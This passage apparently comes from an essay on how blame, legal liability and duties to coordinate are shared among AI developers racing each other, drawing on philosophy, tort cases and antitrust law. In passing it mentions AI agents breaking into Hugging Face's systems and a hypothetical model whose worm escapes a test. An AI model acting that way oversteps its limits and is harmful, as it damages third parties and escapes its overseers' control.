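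The early developers can't rely on this too heavily, because Miller makes an exception for harms that people can see coming. He imagines ten travellers crossing a desert with one camel to carry their heavy bags. The first bags do no harm by themselves, but everyone can predict that the camel will collapse before all ten travellers have loaded theirs. The travellers are equally responsible, whatever order they load in. Miller thinks early emitters were different because they knew little about the danger and couldn't know what later generations would do. OpenAI's founders were closer to the travellers, because they already worried in 2015 that AI might endanger humanity.

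Another philosopher, Joseph Chan, thinks Miller lets early users off too lightly. In Chan's example, one community has long used a fallen tree to cross a ravine and trade, while its neighbours have crossed only occasionally, for medical help. When the neighbours start trading as well, the tree turns out to be too weak and everyone needs a new bridge. Chan would charge the old traders more. Miller replies that this is fair only if each of their crossings had weakened the tree. If it would have lasted indefinitely under the old traffic, the two communities should share the cost, perhaps according to how much each will gain from the new bridge.

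This disagreement carries over to AI. If every advance since 2010 has used up some of the time available for safety work, the companies that have raced longest bear the most blame. If the danger comes mainly from several rich companies competing at the frontier, DeepMind's years with little competition hardly count. The second view seems better supported for the years before 2015, when nobody was hurrying DeepMind and its systems were far from dangerous. It is much less convincing for OpenAI's later scaling work, because that work showed other companies how to compete.

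Miller recommends that countries share the cost of cutting emissions through equal sacrifice. He exempts countries with widespread poverty and asks every other country to give up the same amount of economic growth per person. A country that can cut emissions cheaply must therefore cut more. Countries that have already cut a lot will usually find further cuts expensive, so the rule gives them some credit. A similar rule for AI would ask each developer to give up a comparable amount of growth relative to its size, and would require the biggest changes from those that had done least for safety. A struggling developer couldn't claim the exemption for poor countries, because that exists to protect people's basic needs.

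McLaughlin relies mainly on ability to pay, partly because it can serve as a proxy for responsibility for past emissions. This works for climate change because the countries that industrialised first are now mostly rich. It works less well for AI, where Google and Microsoft have more money than OpenAI or Anthropic but did less to set the pace in 2026.

### Five positions in the race

*Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) lists six reasons a party can have a duty to deal with a problem: it caused the problem, it is to blame, it benefits, it is especially able to help, it belongs to the same community as the victims, or it has outcome responsibility, which means that the result is properly credited to its choices even if it isn't to blame. Miller uses the same six in his general theory and weighs them equally, according to Dzah.

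For AI, five criteria seem most useful: contribution, foresight, power to change the outcome, benefit, and ability to bear the cost. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the record of who led the race and when. A company can hold more than one position. OpenAI moved first with a public chatbot, Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, and both are now market leaders.

| Position | Contribution | Foresight | Power | Benefit | Ability to bear the cost |
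|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | High at the start | Limited at first | Depends on its place now | Usually high | Depends on its place now |
| Market leader | High | High | High | High | High for a short delay |
| Safety company | High once it reaches the frontier | Very high | High if it leads | High if it leads | High for a short delay |
| Late entrant | Low, unless rivals react | High from the start | Low | Uncertain | Often low |
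| Government | Mostly indirect | High by 2026 | Very high | Indirect | High |

The criteria give the most conflicting results for late entrants. A company like xAI is less to blame than OpenAI when judged by contribution, because it joined a race already under way and the leaders react mainly to each other. But it had years of other people's warnings before it started, so it does worse on foresight. Its low contribution is also partly luck, since a company that tries to overtake the leaders and fails has done less harm than it was willing to risk.

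A safety company's foresight can increase its blame, while its motives can reduce it. Anthropic has studied the dangers closely, so it can't plead ignorance. But it would be perverse if a developer could reduce its blame by not studying them. If companies are judged by what they should have known, Anthropic's extra knowledge adds only a little to its blame, because its rivals had access to much the same evidence. Its safety research may also reduce the harm it contributes to, particularly if other companies adopt that research. Good intentions can matter to blame too, though none of the five criteria covers them. They count for less if the company chose a riskier course than its aims required, such as leading the field instead of staying just behind.

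Governments rank near the bottom if blame is divided by contribution to the race, but at the top if it is divided by power to stop it. A White House order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, so the US government could probably slow the development of new ones too. That power is a strong reason to think the government has a duty to act, and it may deserve blame if it doesn't and has no good excuse. But the government's power to stop OpenAI doesn't remove any duty OpenAI had to stop itself.

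Much of the disagreement disappears if blame for the race is separated from the cost of putting things right. How much a party is to blame depends partly on its contribution, its foresight and the power it had at the time. Benefit and ability to pay are mainly reasons to ask a party to bear costs, since being rich doesn't make a company guiltier. The link between blame and cost is disputed. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that contributing to a collective harm always creates a duty to cover its costs. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory could leave a state with no duty to remedy suffering that it had caused and was to blame for. A similar problem would arise if taxpayers financed all the work on AI safety because they could best afford it, while the developers that had hurried most paid nothing.

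### Is blame a fixed sum?

Talk of shares of blame suggests that the total is fixed, so that more for one party means less for another. Some things do work this way. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes carbon emissions as zero-sum, because whatever one country emits is no longer available to anyone else. The cost of repairing a harm is also fixed, so if one company pays less, someone else has to pay more.

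A developer's blame doesn't seem to shrink just because someone else could also have stopped the race, but its share under the Shapley value does. Suppose that a government, R, could also have stopped the race between L, F and G, and didn't. Four parties can join a group in 24 orders. F makes the difference only in the two orders that begin with G and then F, and G only in the two that begin with F and then G. L and R make the difference in ten orders each, so R's share is 10/24, or 5/12. L's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12, and each follower's from 1/6 to 1/12.

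But L did what it did before, knew the same things, and could have stopped just as easily. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, its degree of responsibility is still 1. It is hard to see why L's executives should feel less guilty on learning that a government could have stopped them. If they should feel less guilty, every developer would have a reason to look for more people to accuse.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among the people involved. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man, and either shot alone would have killed him. On Zimmerman's view, each shooter is as responsible for the death as a lone killer would be. This seems right, because neither shooter did less than a lone killer does.

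Zimmerman said the same about a case in which it takes both bullets to kill the man, and here his claim is easier to doubt. He pointed out that every killer relies on conditions beyond his control, such as a clear path for the bullet. But another person's shot is naturally seen as a cause of the death, while a clear path is only a background condition. Each shooter may therefore have caused the death only in part. The AI race is more like this case because it takes at least two companies to race, so a developer could reasonably claim to have caused only part of it.

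Even so, the shares of blame for an outcome needn't add up to one person's full blame. Suppose the other bullet came from a gun that went off by accident on a shelf. The remaining shooter would have contributed as much as before, and nobody would be to blame for the rest, so the total would be less than one person's full blame. In other cases, the total can be several times as much.

Rivals can still affect how much a developer is to blame, because they can affect its options. If OpenAI's speed made it harder for Anthropic to slow down, then Anthropic is less to blame for carrying on, just as it would be if a fire at a data centre had made slowing down equally hard. Anthropic's blame doesn't shrink merely because OpenAI is also to blame. To reduce its own blame by pointing to a rival, a developer therefore has to show what the rival's conduct prevented it from doing or made too difficult.

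## How does the law treat parties who cause harm together?

When several people cause one injury, judges have to decide who pays, even if philosophers leave the division of blame unsettled. Most of the rules for this belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which lets injured people sue for compensation.

Legal liability is only a rough guide to moral blame. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that if a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour must compensate you even if he took reasonable precautions. Lawyers call this strict liability. Conversely, a reckless driver who happens to hit nobody owes no compensation but still deserves blame.

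### Two road races

Ronald Bierczynski, 17, and Robert Race, 18, were driving to work in separate cars near Wilmington, Delaware. Cecil Rogers, an oncoming driver with his daughter in the car, said they came down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles per hour, where the limit was 25. Race pulled in behind Bierczynski, lost control and slid sideways for about 300 feet into Rogers's car. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the collision.

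Rogers and his daughter sued both drivers, Bierczynski and Race, and the jury found both negligent. Bierczynski appealed, arguing that he hadn't caused the accident, but the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld the verdict in *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968). It held that everyone who races on a public road is liable to an outsider hurt in the race, whichever car did the damage, because each racer has "induced and encouraged" the other's wrong. Both drivers denied that they had been racing, but the judges thought it unimportant whether this was technically a race. It was enough that the jury could infer that Bierczynski had kept up his speed to stop Race from passing him.

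Under this ruling, a driver who speeds up to stay in front has joined the race. Developers who hurry a release to stay ahead of a rival are doing something similar, though no law limits their speed.

Seven years earlier, in *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had reversed a racer's jury conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Root had accepted another driver's challenge to race at night on a rural highway. The challenger tried to overtake him in a no-passing zone, drove head-on into a truck and died.

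The majority held that Root was not guilty of manslaughter because a crime requires a more direct cause than a tort does. In an earlier tort case, Pennsylvania judges had made an employer pay after his driver double-parked a truck and a passing car hit a child walking around it. If criminal law used the same test of causation and the child had died, the truck driver would have been guilty of manslaughter, which the majority found unthinkable. Nobody had forced Root's challenger to swerve into the oncoming lane. Justice Eagen dissented, arguing that the challenger had reacted naturally to a situation that Root "helped create". Justice Bell voted with the majority but called the racing "outrageous", and none of the three justices who wrote opinions defended the way Root drove.

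Besides the type of law, the two cases differ in that Root's challenger was a racer himself, while Rogers and his daughter were outsiders. In a 1962 Pennsylvania civil case, a driver named Kump relied on *Root* to argue that he couldn't be liable to a woman whose car his opponent had hit. Judge Sheely refused to dismiss her claim. He thought *Root* would have posed "a different problem" if someone other than the overtaking driver had been hurt, and he pointed out that two people can't race without each other's help.

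Members of the public are in the same position as Rogers and his daughter. A company that ruined itself trying to overtake OpenAI would be more like Root's challenger, and would have a weak claim against OpenAI.

### Do rival developers act in concert?

Lawyers call joint wrongdoing of this kind concerted action. Many American courts follow the definition in section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It lists three ways one party can be liable for harm that another's wrongful conduct does to an outsider.

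| What the party did | Would rival developers fit? |
|---|---|
| Acted wrongfully in concert with the other, or under a common design | Probably not, unless they had some understanding about the unsafe conduct itself |
| Knew that the other was breaching a duty, and substantially assisted or encouraged it | Perhaps, if one knowingly urged another to skip precautions |
| Substantially assisted the other in bringing about the wrongful result, while also breaching its own duty to the victim | Perhaps, if both were careless and competitive pressure counts as assistance |

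Developers can't escape liability simply because they never agreed to race. A tacit understanding is enough to establish concerted action, and some courts have not required even that. Sheely cites a 1917 case in which two motorists reached an intersection, both turned without slowing down, and one hit a pedestrian. The court found no prior "community of thought" between the motorists but held both liable because of their "community of action".

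A greater difficulty is that competition between companies is lawful and usually welcome, whereas racing on a public road is negligent in itself. Satya Nadella challenged Google to compete in search in 2023, but a plaintiff would need evidence that Microsoft had also encouraged Google to be careless.

Judges have been wary of applying concerted action to whole industries. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), companies had relied on one another's testing and marketing of a harmful drug. The majority of the Supreme Court of California called this "parallel or imitative conduct" and held that it wasn't concerted action, because otherwise almost any manufacturer could be liable for the defective products of its entire industry. The majority also doubted that companies could be liable for encouraging one another, under a tacit understanding, not to do something. That doubt would weaken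 a claim that developers had jointly skipped safety tests.

AI developers have done more than imitate one another, however. Google shortened its reviews because of ChatGPT, and OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because it feared its rivals. This is closer to two drivers spurring each other on than to drug companies using the same formula. But the California judges observed that concerted-action cases usually involve a few people who injure one victim over a short time, while the AI race has lasted for years and endangers almost everyone. A claim of concerted action against rival developers would probably fail today, unless the plaintiff could show that one company knew another was being careless and encouraged it. Blaming a developer morally for provoking its rivals is easier, because moral blame doesn't depend on whether a court would count provocation as assistance.

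Two developers could still be liable for the same injury without acting in concert, if each was careless and their acts combined to cause it. Suppose a criminal uses A's model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and B's model to write the attack, and both companies had negligently left out safeguards. An injured patient might be able to sue both. But A would be liable for its own missing safeguards, not for making B hurry.

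### Who pays the victim, and who pays whom

Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, when several defendants are liable for one injury, the victim can collect all of the compensation from any one of them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired in another man's direction and a shot injured his eye, but nobody could tell whose shot it was. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that he hadn't caused it, because otherwise both might escape liability and the victim would get nothing.

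A defendant who pays more than its share can seek contribution, a partial repayment, from the others. Suppose a victim wins $10 million and the court assigns 70% of the responsibility to A and 30% to B. The victim may collect the whole $10 million from B, which can then claim $7 million from A. If A is bankrupt, B bears the loss. Many American states have since limited the rule, often by requiring a defendant with a small share to pay only that share.

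The rule combines two ideas that compete in philosophy. Each wrongdoer is liable to the victim for the whole harm, much as Michael Zimmerman thought each of two shooters was fully responsible for a death. The wrongdoers then divide the liability among themselves in shares that add up to 100%, as they do with the Shapley value. If B's only complaint is that A was also at fault, B can seek A's share from A after the victim has been paid. In the Delaware case, Robert Race didn't appeal but joined the Rogers family in defending the judgment, presumably because he would have had to pay all of it if Bierczynski had escaped liability.

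The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would apply joint and several liability to the companies that build, distribute and deploy a defective AI model. Courts would divide the cost according to how much each company contributed to the harm and the defect, what it could know about the risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. Most accounts of blame also consider both knowledge and causation. The bill covers only companies that contributed to the model that did the damage, so a rival whose competition made the developer hurry would pay nothing.

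### When nobody knows whose product did the harm

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage. Sindell later developed a bladder tumour, which she blamed on the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills. The rule from *Summers v. Tice* didn't fit, because she had sued only a few of the companies and the one that made the pills may not have been among them.

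The California court let her proceed under a new theory, market-share liability. If she sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES, each would pay a portion of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

If 1,000 women each had injuries worth $1 million, a company that sold 20% of the drug would pay each woman $200,000, or $200 million in all. Its own pills probably injured about 200 of the women, so its total payment would roughly match the harm it did. In any single case, though, there would be an 80% chance that it was paying for an injury it did not cause. Justice Richardson objected to this in his dissent.

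Market-share liability might suit cases where nobody can trace an AI agent's attack to a particular model. But DES had the same formula whoever made it, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, and the company with the most customers may also have the best safeguards. Market share is an even worse measure of who drives the race. Anthropic's chatbot had no market share in 2022, yet it helped provoke the release of ChatGPT.

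The California judges also considered a federal case that is closer to AI in one respect, *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972). Blasting caps with no individual warnings had exploded and hurt thirteen children. Six companies made nearly all the caps in the United States and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. The federal court reasoned that the companies could have jointly controlled the risk. If the children could show that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove it wasn't responsible. The court thought this might be fair in an industry of five or ten producers, but not in one with countless small ones.

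The frontier developers are few enough for a comparison with *Hall*. They also have the Frontier Model Forum. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes it as an industry-supported group whose top priority is to identify best practices and support safety standards. If developers jointly settled on a low standard, *Hall* would be an awkward precedent for them. But it would help only someone injured by one of their products, because the court was dealing with plaintiffs who couldn't identify the manufacturer.

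### Making rivals pay for one another

The proposal that comes closest to making developers liable for the race doesn't require proof that they acted in concert. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the others should pay the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, model sizes and AI revenue.

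Suppose A causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion. B, C and D must pay the other $300 billion. If their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, they owe $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion. If B thinks there is a 1% chance of this happening next year, its expected bill is $1.5 billion, so halving the risk from A would be worth up to $750 million to B.

Friedman hopes developers would therefore watch one another. They might agree to outside audits, or set up a mutual insurance company that gave better cover to safer members, as many large American law firms have done. They would also have a reason to share tools for keeping AI under control. A company can't easily profit from such tools now, because others can copy them, but under this scheme it would lower its expected bill by giving them away. Friedman would add an exemption from antitrust law to remove any doubt that rivals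 could make safety agreements.

He modelled the scheme on state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover the customers of a failed insurer. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total fund of about $15 billion. If that fund runs out, Congress must consider whether more relief is needed.

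Congress capped nuclear plant owners' liability to encourage investment in nuclear power, whereas Friedman wants AI developers to bear more of the risk they create. The nuclear scheme also provides little evidence about whether rivals would police one another. No American accident has ever cost more than the first layer of insurance covers (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025), so no owner has had to pay for another's accident. Even if one did, it would pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor and take more than six years to pay in full.

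One objection to shared residual liability is that A might take more risks if others will help pay for them. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only once A has run out of money. He admits that this could backfire if A's researchers then moved to a less scrupulous company. Lawmakers could instead require the other companies to pay before A runs out of money, and treat their payments as loans to A. He also points out that the public already bears the losses a bankrupt company can't cover. Rivals who had to bear those losses would be better placed than the public to object to A's conduct.

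The suggested measure of riskiness is a weaker part of the plan. Computing power, model size and revenue show how large a developer is, but are a poor guide to how careful it is. A large, careful company could owe more than a small, careless one, so it would have less reason to be careful than Friedman hopes. Regulators would need to measure safety directly, which is much harder.

The companies might also be unable to pay for a large disaster, and no fund could compensate anyone for human extinction. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times the size of the nuclear fund. A disaster that bankrupted one AI company would probably also sharply lower the value of the others, just when they had to pay. Reddy, a commentator on AI insurance, argues that no private pool could absorb the cost of an engineered pandemic and that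 the government would have to step in.

Making a careful company, B, pay for a careless one, A, would be unfair as a punishment, but the payment wouldn't imply that B did anything wrong, just as a sound insurer isn't to blame when another insurer fails. Even if B had pushed A into haste, its share under the formula wouldn't measure its blame for that. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law, since A's rivals would have little to fear if courts rarely held A liable.

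### "Our rivals did the same"

Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an AI model writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. The three writers thought the developer might well be liable. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a broadly similar but milder incident.

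If an outside company sued over such an incident, the developer couldn't defeat the claim merely by showing that its rivals took no better care. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed how courts use standards in technology cases and found that compliance with them is "almost never conclusive".

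Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that falling short of industry standards is strong evidence of negligence. A developer therefore takes a real legal risk by falling behind careful rivals. Matching careless rivals gives it some protection, though limited, because common practice counts as evidence of reasonable care and a jury may hesitate to condemn a company for doing what everyone else did.

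Competitive pressure could also matter when a court considers what a precaution would have cost. Hand later proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose another week of testing would cost a developer $100 million in sales and lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The week would prevent $200 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. If competition raised the cost to $300 million, the developer could argue that skipping the week was reasonable. But a court would have good reason to discount the lost sales, because most of them would go to rivals and society as a whole would lose much less than $300 million.

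Under strict liability, the argument about rivals would hardly matter, because a developer would have to pay for the harm it caused however careful it had been. Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes this for frontier AI, which it compares to blasting and storing explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably agree, but note that judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

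Negligence law has limits that matter for catastrophic risks. A victim must trace the injury to a particular developer, and can't collect more than the company has. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability but warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He therefore thinks there is an urgent need for regulation that applies before any harm occurs. A few states have begun to introduce such regulation.

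Tort law also does little about speed itself. If Google's hurried release of Bard had injured someone, the victim could have sued Google but would have struggled to sue Microsoft, even though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had wanted to make Google "dance" and might have deserved some of the blame.

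## Must a developer seek agreement with its rivals?

A court can make a developer pay for harm it has done, but it won't usually ask whether the developer tried to agree with its rivals on a slower pace. Several philosophers think that when people can prevent a harm only by acting together, each has a duty to help make that happen. If they are right, a developer that really can't slow down alone still has a duty to work towards slowing down with others.

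### Strangers who should have organised

Virginia Held opened the debate in a 1970 paper on whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In one of her examples, seven strangers are in a subway car when one of them strangles another. The other five could stop him together, but they do nothing. Held would blame them as a group if any reasonable person could see what they should do together and if doing it would clearly turn out well. When the right action isn't obvious, as in her example of three passers-by at a collapsed building, she blames the strangers for not forming a group that could decide what to do.

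A full pause in AI development doesn't meet Held's conditions, because informed people disagree about whether it would help. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI can disagree about how much to slow down and still see that they need some way of deciding. On Held's view, they can be blamed if they don't set one up. Unlike Held's passengers, though, the developers are competitors, and one that acts first may lose customers to those that don't act.

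Hans Bernhard Schmid puts less weight on organisation. He thinks strangers can be to blame for failing to team up if they had the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. The developers have had some of that knowledge since 2023, when Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published a plan for coordinated pausing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its steps:

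1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and stops work on similar models.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

So the developers can't say that nobody knows what joint action would look like, though checking whether a rival has really stopped is still a hard technical problem.

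### A duty to form a group

Stephanie Collins thinks an unorganised set of people can't have duties of its own, because it can't make decisions. In *Group Duties* (2019) she sorts groups by whether their members share goals and a procedure for making decisions.

| Group | Shared goals? | Shared procedure? | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | No | No | Each member, which should do its best given what it expects the others to do |
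| Coalition | Yes | No | Each member, which should do its part in a joint plan, presuming that the others will do theirs |
| Collective | Yes | Yes | The group itself, whose members should use their roles to help it meet them |

Each AI company is a collective. Together, the companies might be only a combination, in which case each should respond to what it expects its rivals to do. A developer that uses the rival defence reasons this way. But the companies' leaders often say that they all want powerful AI to arrive safely. If that is true, the companies are a coalition, and each should do its part on the presumption that the others will too. A developer can't consistently claim in public to share its rivals' goal and then set its pace as if they had no goal in common.

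Even members of a mere combination may have to do more than respond to one another. Collins argues in *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties* that when only an organised group could do something morally important and no such group exists, each person may have a duty to take steps towards forming one, as long as the steps have a reasonable chance of success and aren't too demanding. The new group would then have the duty to act. Kahn, in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, extends this to people who are likely to contribute to an injustice in future, and describes their duty as precautionary. Kahn's account fits the developers better than the subway car does, because they would be helping to cause the harm as well as failing to prevent it.

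The developers lack a group with the power to decide which test results should stop training, and whose training they should stop. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't have this power. Its members use it to share information and agree on principles, but they still set their own pace.

### Thinking as a "we"

Anne Schwenkenbecher doubts that the type of group should come first. In Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, she begins with a trail ride on which one of three riders had a bad fall and the other two jumped off their horses. Nobody needs to classify the two riders before deciding that they should help. She would start with what the parties know and can work out together. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations*, sets three conditions for a collective obligation:

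1. The parties can solve a morally important problem together but not individually.
2. Conscientious thought leads all of them, or enough of them, to believe that one of their joint options is morally best.
3. Enough of them are able to work out what each should do to carry it out.

The developers meet the first condition for a long slowdown, but not for a few more weeks of testing, which each can manage alone. They partly meet the second. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day he published it, but they endorsed its general direction without endorsing a specific plan. On the third condition, Alaga and Schuett's scheme gives each company a fairly definite role.

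Schwenkenbecher distinguishes people who reason as individuals, looking for the best response to what others do, from people who "we-reason", starting from what the parties could achieve together. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that reasons as an individual races. A developer that we-reasons sees that each gets 3 if both pace and only 2 if both race, so it does its part by pacing.

If only one developer reasons like this, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4, so it matters that enough parties reach the same conclusion and know that they have. Schwenkenbecher (2021) argues in *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle* that people with a joint obligation may be responsible for coordinating their activity and producing this shared knowledge, as well as for their own contributions. A developer that suspects it is the only one thinking as a "we" should therefore find out whether it is before it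 paces or gives up.

### Working for an agreement or acting as if one existed

Elizabeth Cripps, in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), asks what people should do when they could prevent serious harm together without sacrificing too much but haven't organised. She distinguishes promoting collective action, such as by campaigning for a climate treaty, from "mimicking" it, which means doing what a fair collective scheme would require of you if it existed, such as giving up flying. Cripps thinks promotion usually takes priority, because one person's restraint may achieve very little without a scheme.

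A developer would be mimicking an agreement if it stopped training as soon as its model failed a test, though no rival had promised to do the same. Under Cripps's ordering of duties, this may not be its main duty. It could do more good by persuading other companies and governments to accept the same stopping rule, and they may listen only if it stays near the frontier.

This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep racing, but only a developer that is seriously promoting an agreement can use it, which means spending significant money and executives' time on the effort. The two kinds of duty also overlap. Rivals have little reason to trust a company that calls for restraint while speeding up, so some mimicry may be necessary for the campaign to work.

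### Can a developer owe what its rivals can refuse?

Each developer has a duty to take steps that could lead to an agreement, and every developer is able to do that. OpenAI can't make Anthropic agree, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but OpenAI can make an offer by itself. Similarly, a person can owe someone an apology that the other may not accept.

An offer can also be worth making even if it might fail. In the assurance game described earlier, where a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each developer, suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will pace. A does best by racing, which is worth 2.4 on average. If talks raised the chance to 60%, A would do best by pacing, which would be worth 2.8. The talks would be worth having as long as they reduced A's payoff by less than 0.4, a fifth of what A gains if both pace instead of both racing. This counts only A's own interests,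 and the public would gain as well.

A developer seldom knows whether its rivals would refuse an agreement until it has asked them. If they were certain to refuse, there would be little point in trying, but Altman, Hassabis and Musk made refusal harder to assume when they welcomed Amodei's essay.

A developer can break a duty to "try" to reach agreement, although another complaint is that the duty is too vague to break. The duty lets a developer choose how to try, for example by approaching rivals directly or through a government. Parents have similar freedom in how they educate a child, but a parent who never does anything about it has plainly failed. A developer would fail just as plainly if it never named the terms on which it would slow down and opposed every means of checking compliance.

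Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations*, argue that organised groups can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals, with the same weight. Even if a company has a duty to its owners, they can't give it permission that they lack themselves. If it would be wrong for an investor to endanger the public by refusing to talk to a competitor, it is still wrong when a company does it on the investor's behalf.

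The objection is weaker still for companies that told investors to expect this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define a careful project, so OpenAI may never have to act on the promise. But OpenAI's investors knew, or could have known, that the company might one day put its mission before winning.

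### What antitrust law forbids

The legal objection is more serious. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually in this category, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

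The risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which Felstead assesses.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with one auditor, and pauses if the auditor finds danger in its own or a rival's model | Substantial, but the developers would have an argument for the rule of reason |
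| Pausing agreement | The developers sign a contract with one another | High |
| Pausing requirement | A law tells them to pause | None for obeying it |

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause is more likely to hold if the developers make commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and attach consequences to cheating, but that these same features help a plaintiff prove there was an agreement.

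Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

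On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal deal to slow down, largely through the essay and the public replies to it, and that customers would get less for their money. The suit also cites the employees' letter from July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

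The claim looks weak if developers only make public statements, because courts generally require evidence of an agreement, not just of rivals acting alike. But public statements still carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with inviting its only rival to collude through remarks on a call with stock analysts.

### What the law leaves open

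Much coordination is probably lawful already. The subscribers themselves don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Felstead thinks that testing one another's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

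The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives further protection to competitors that sign a contract for joint research. Courts must judge the research under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, they can limit any damages to the actual loss. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, would probably qualify, but an agreed pause probably wouldn't, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

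Some forms of government clearance would help more than others. A developer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would probably respond to a plan. A favorable letter would make a federal case much less likely, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. The department and the FTC could also publish general guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and are now updating them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Under the old guidelines, the agencies generally did not challenge collaborations with a combined market share of 20% or less, but that would not help the industry's leading companies.

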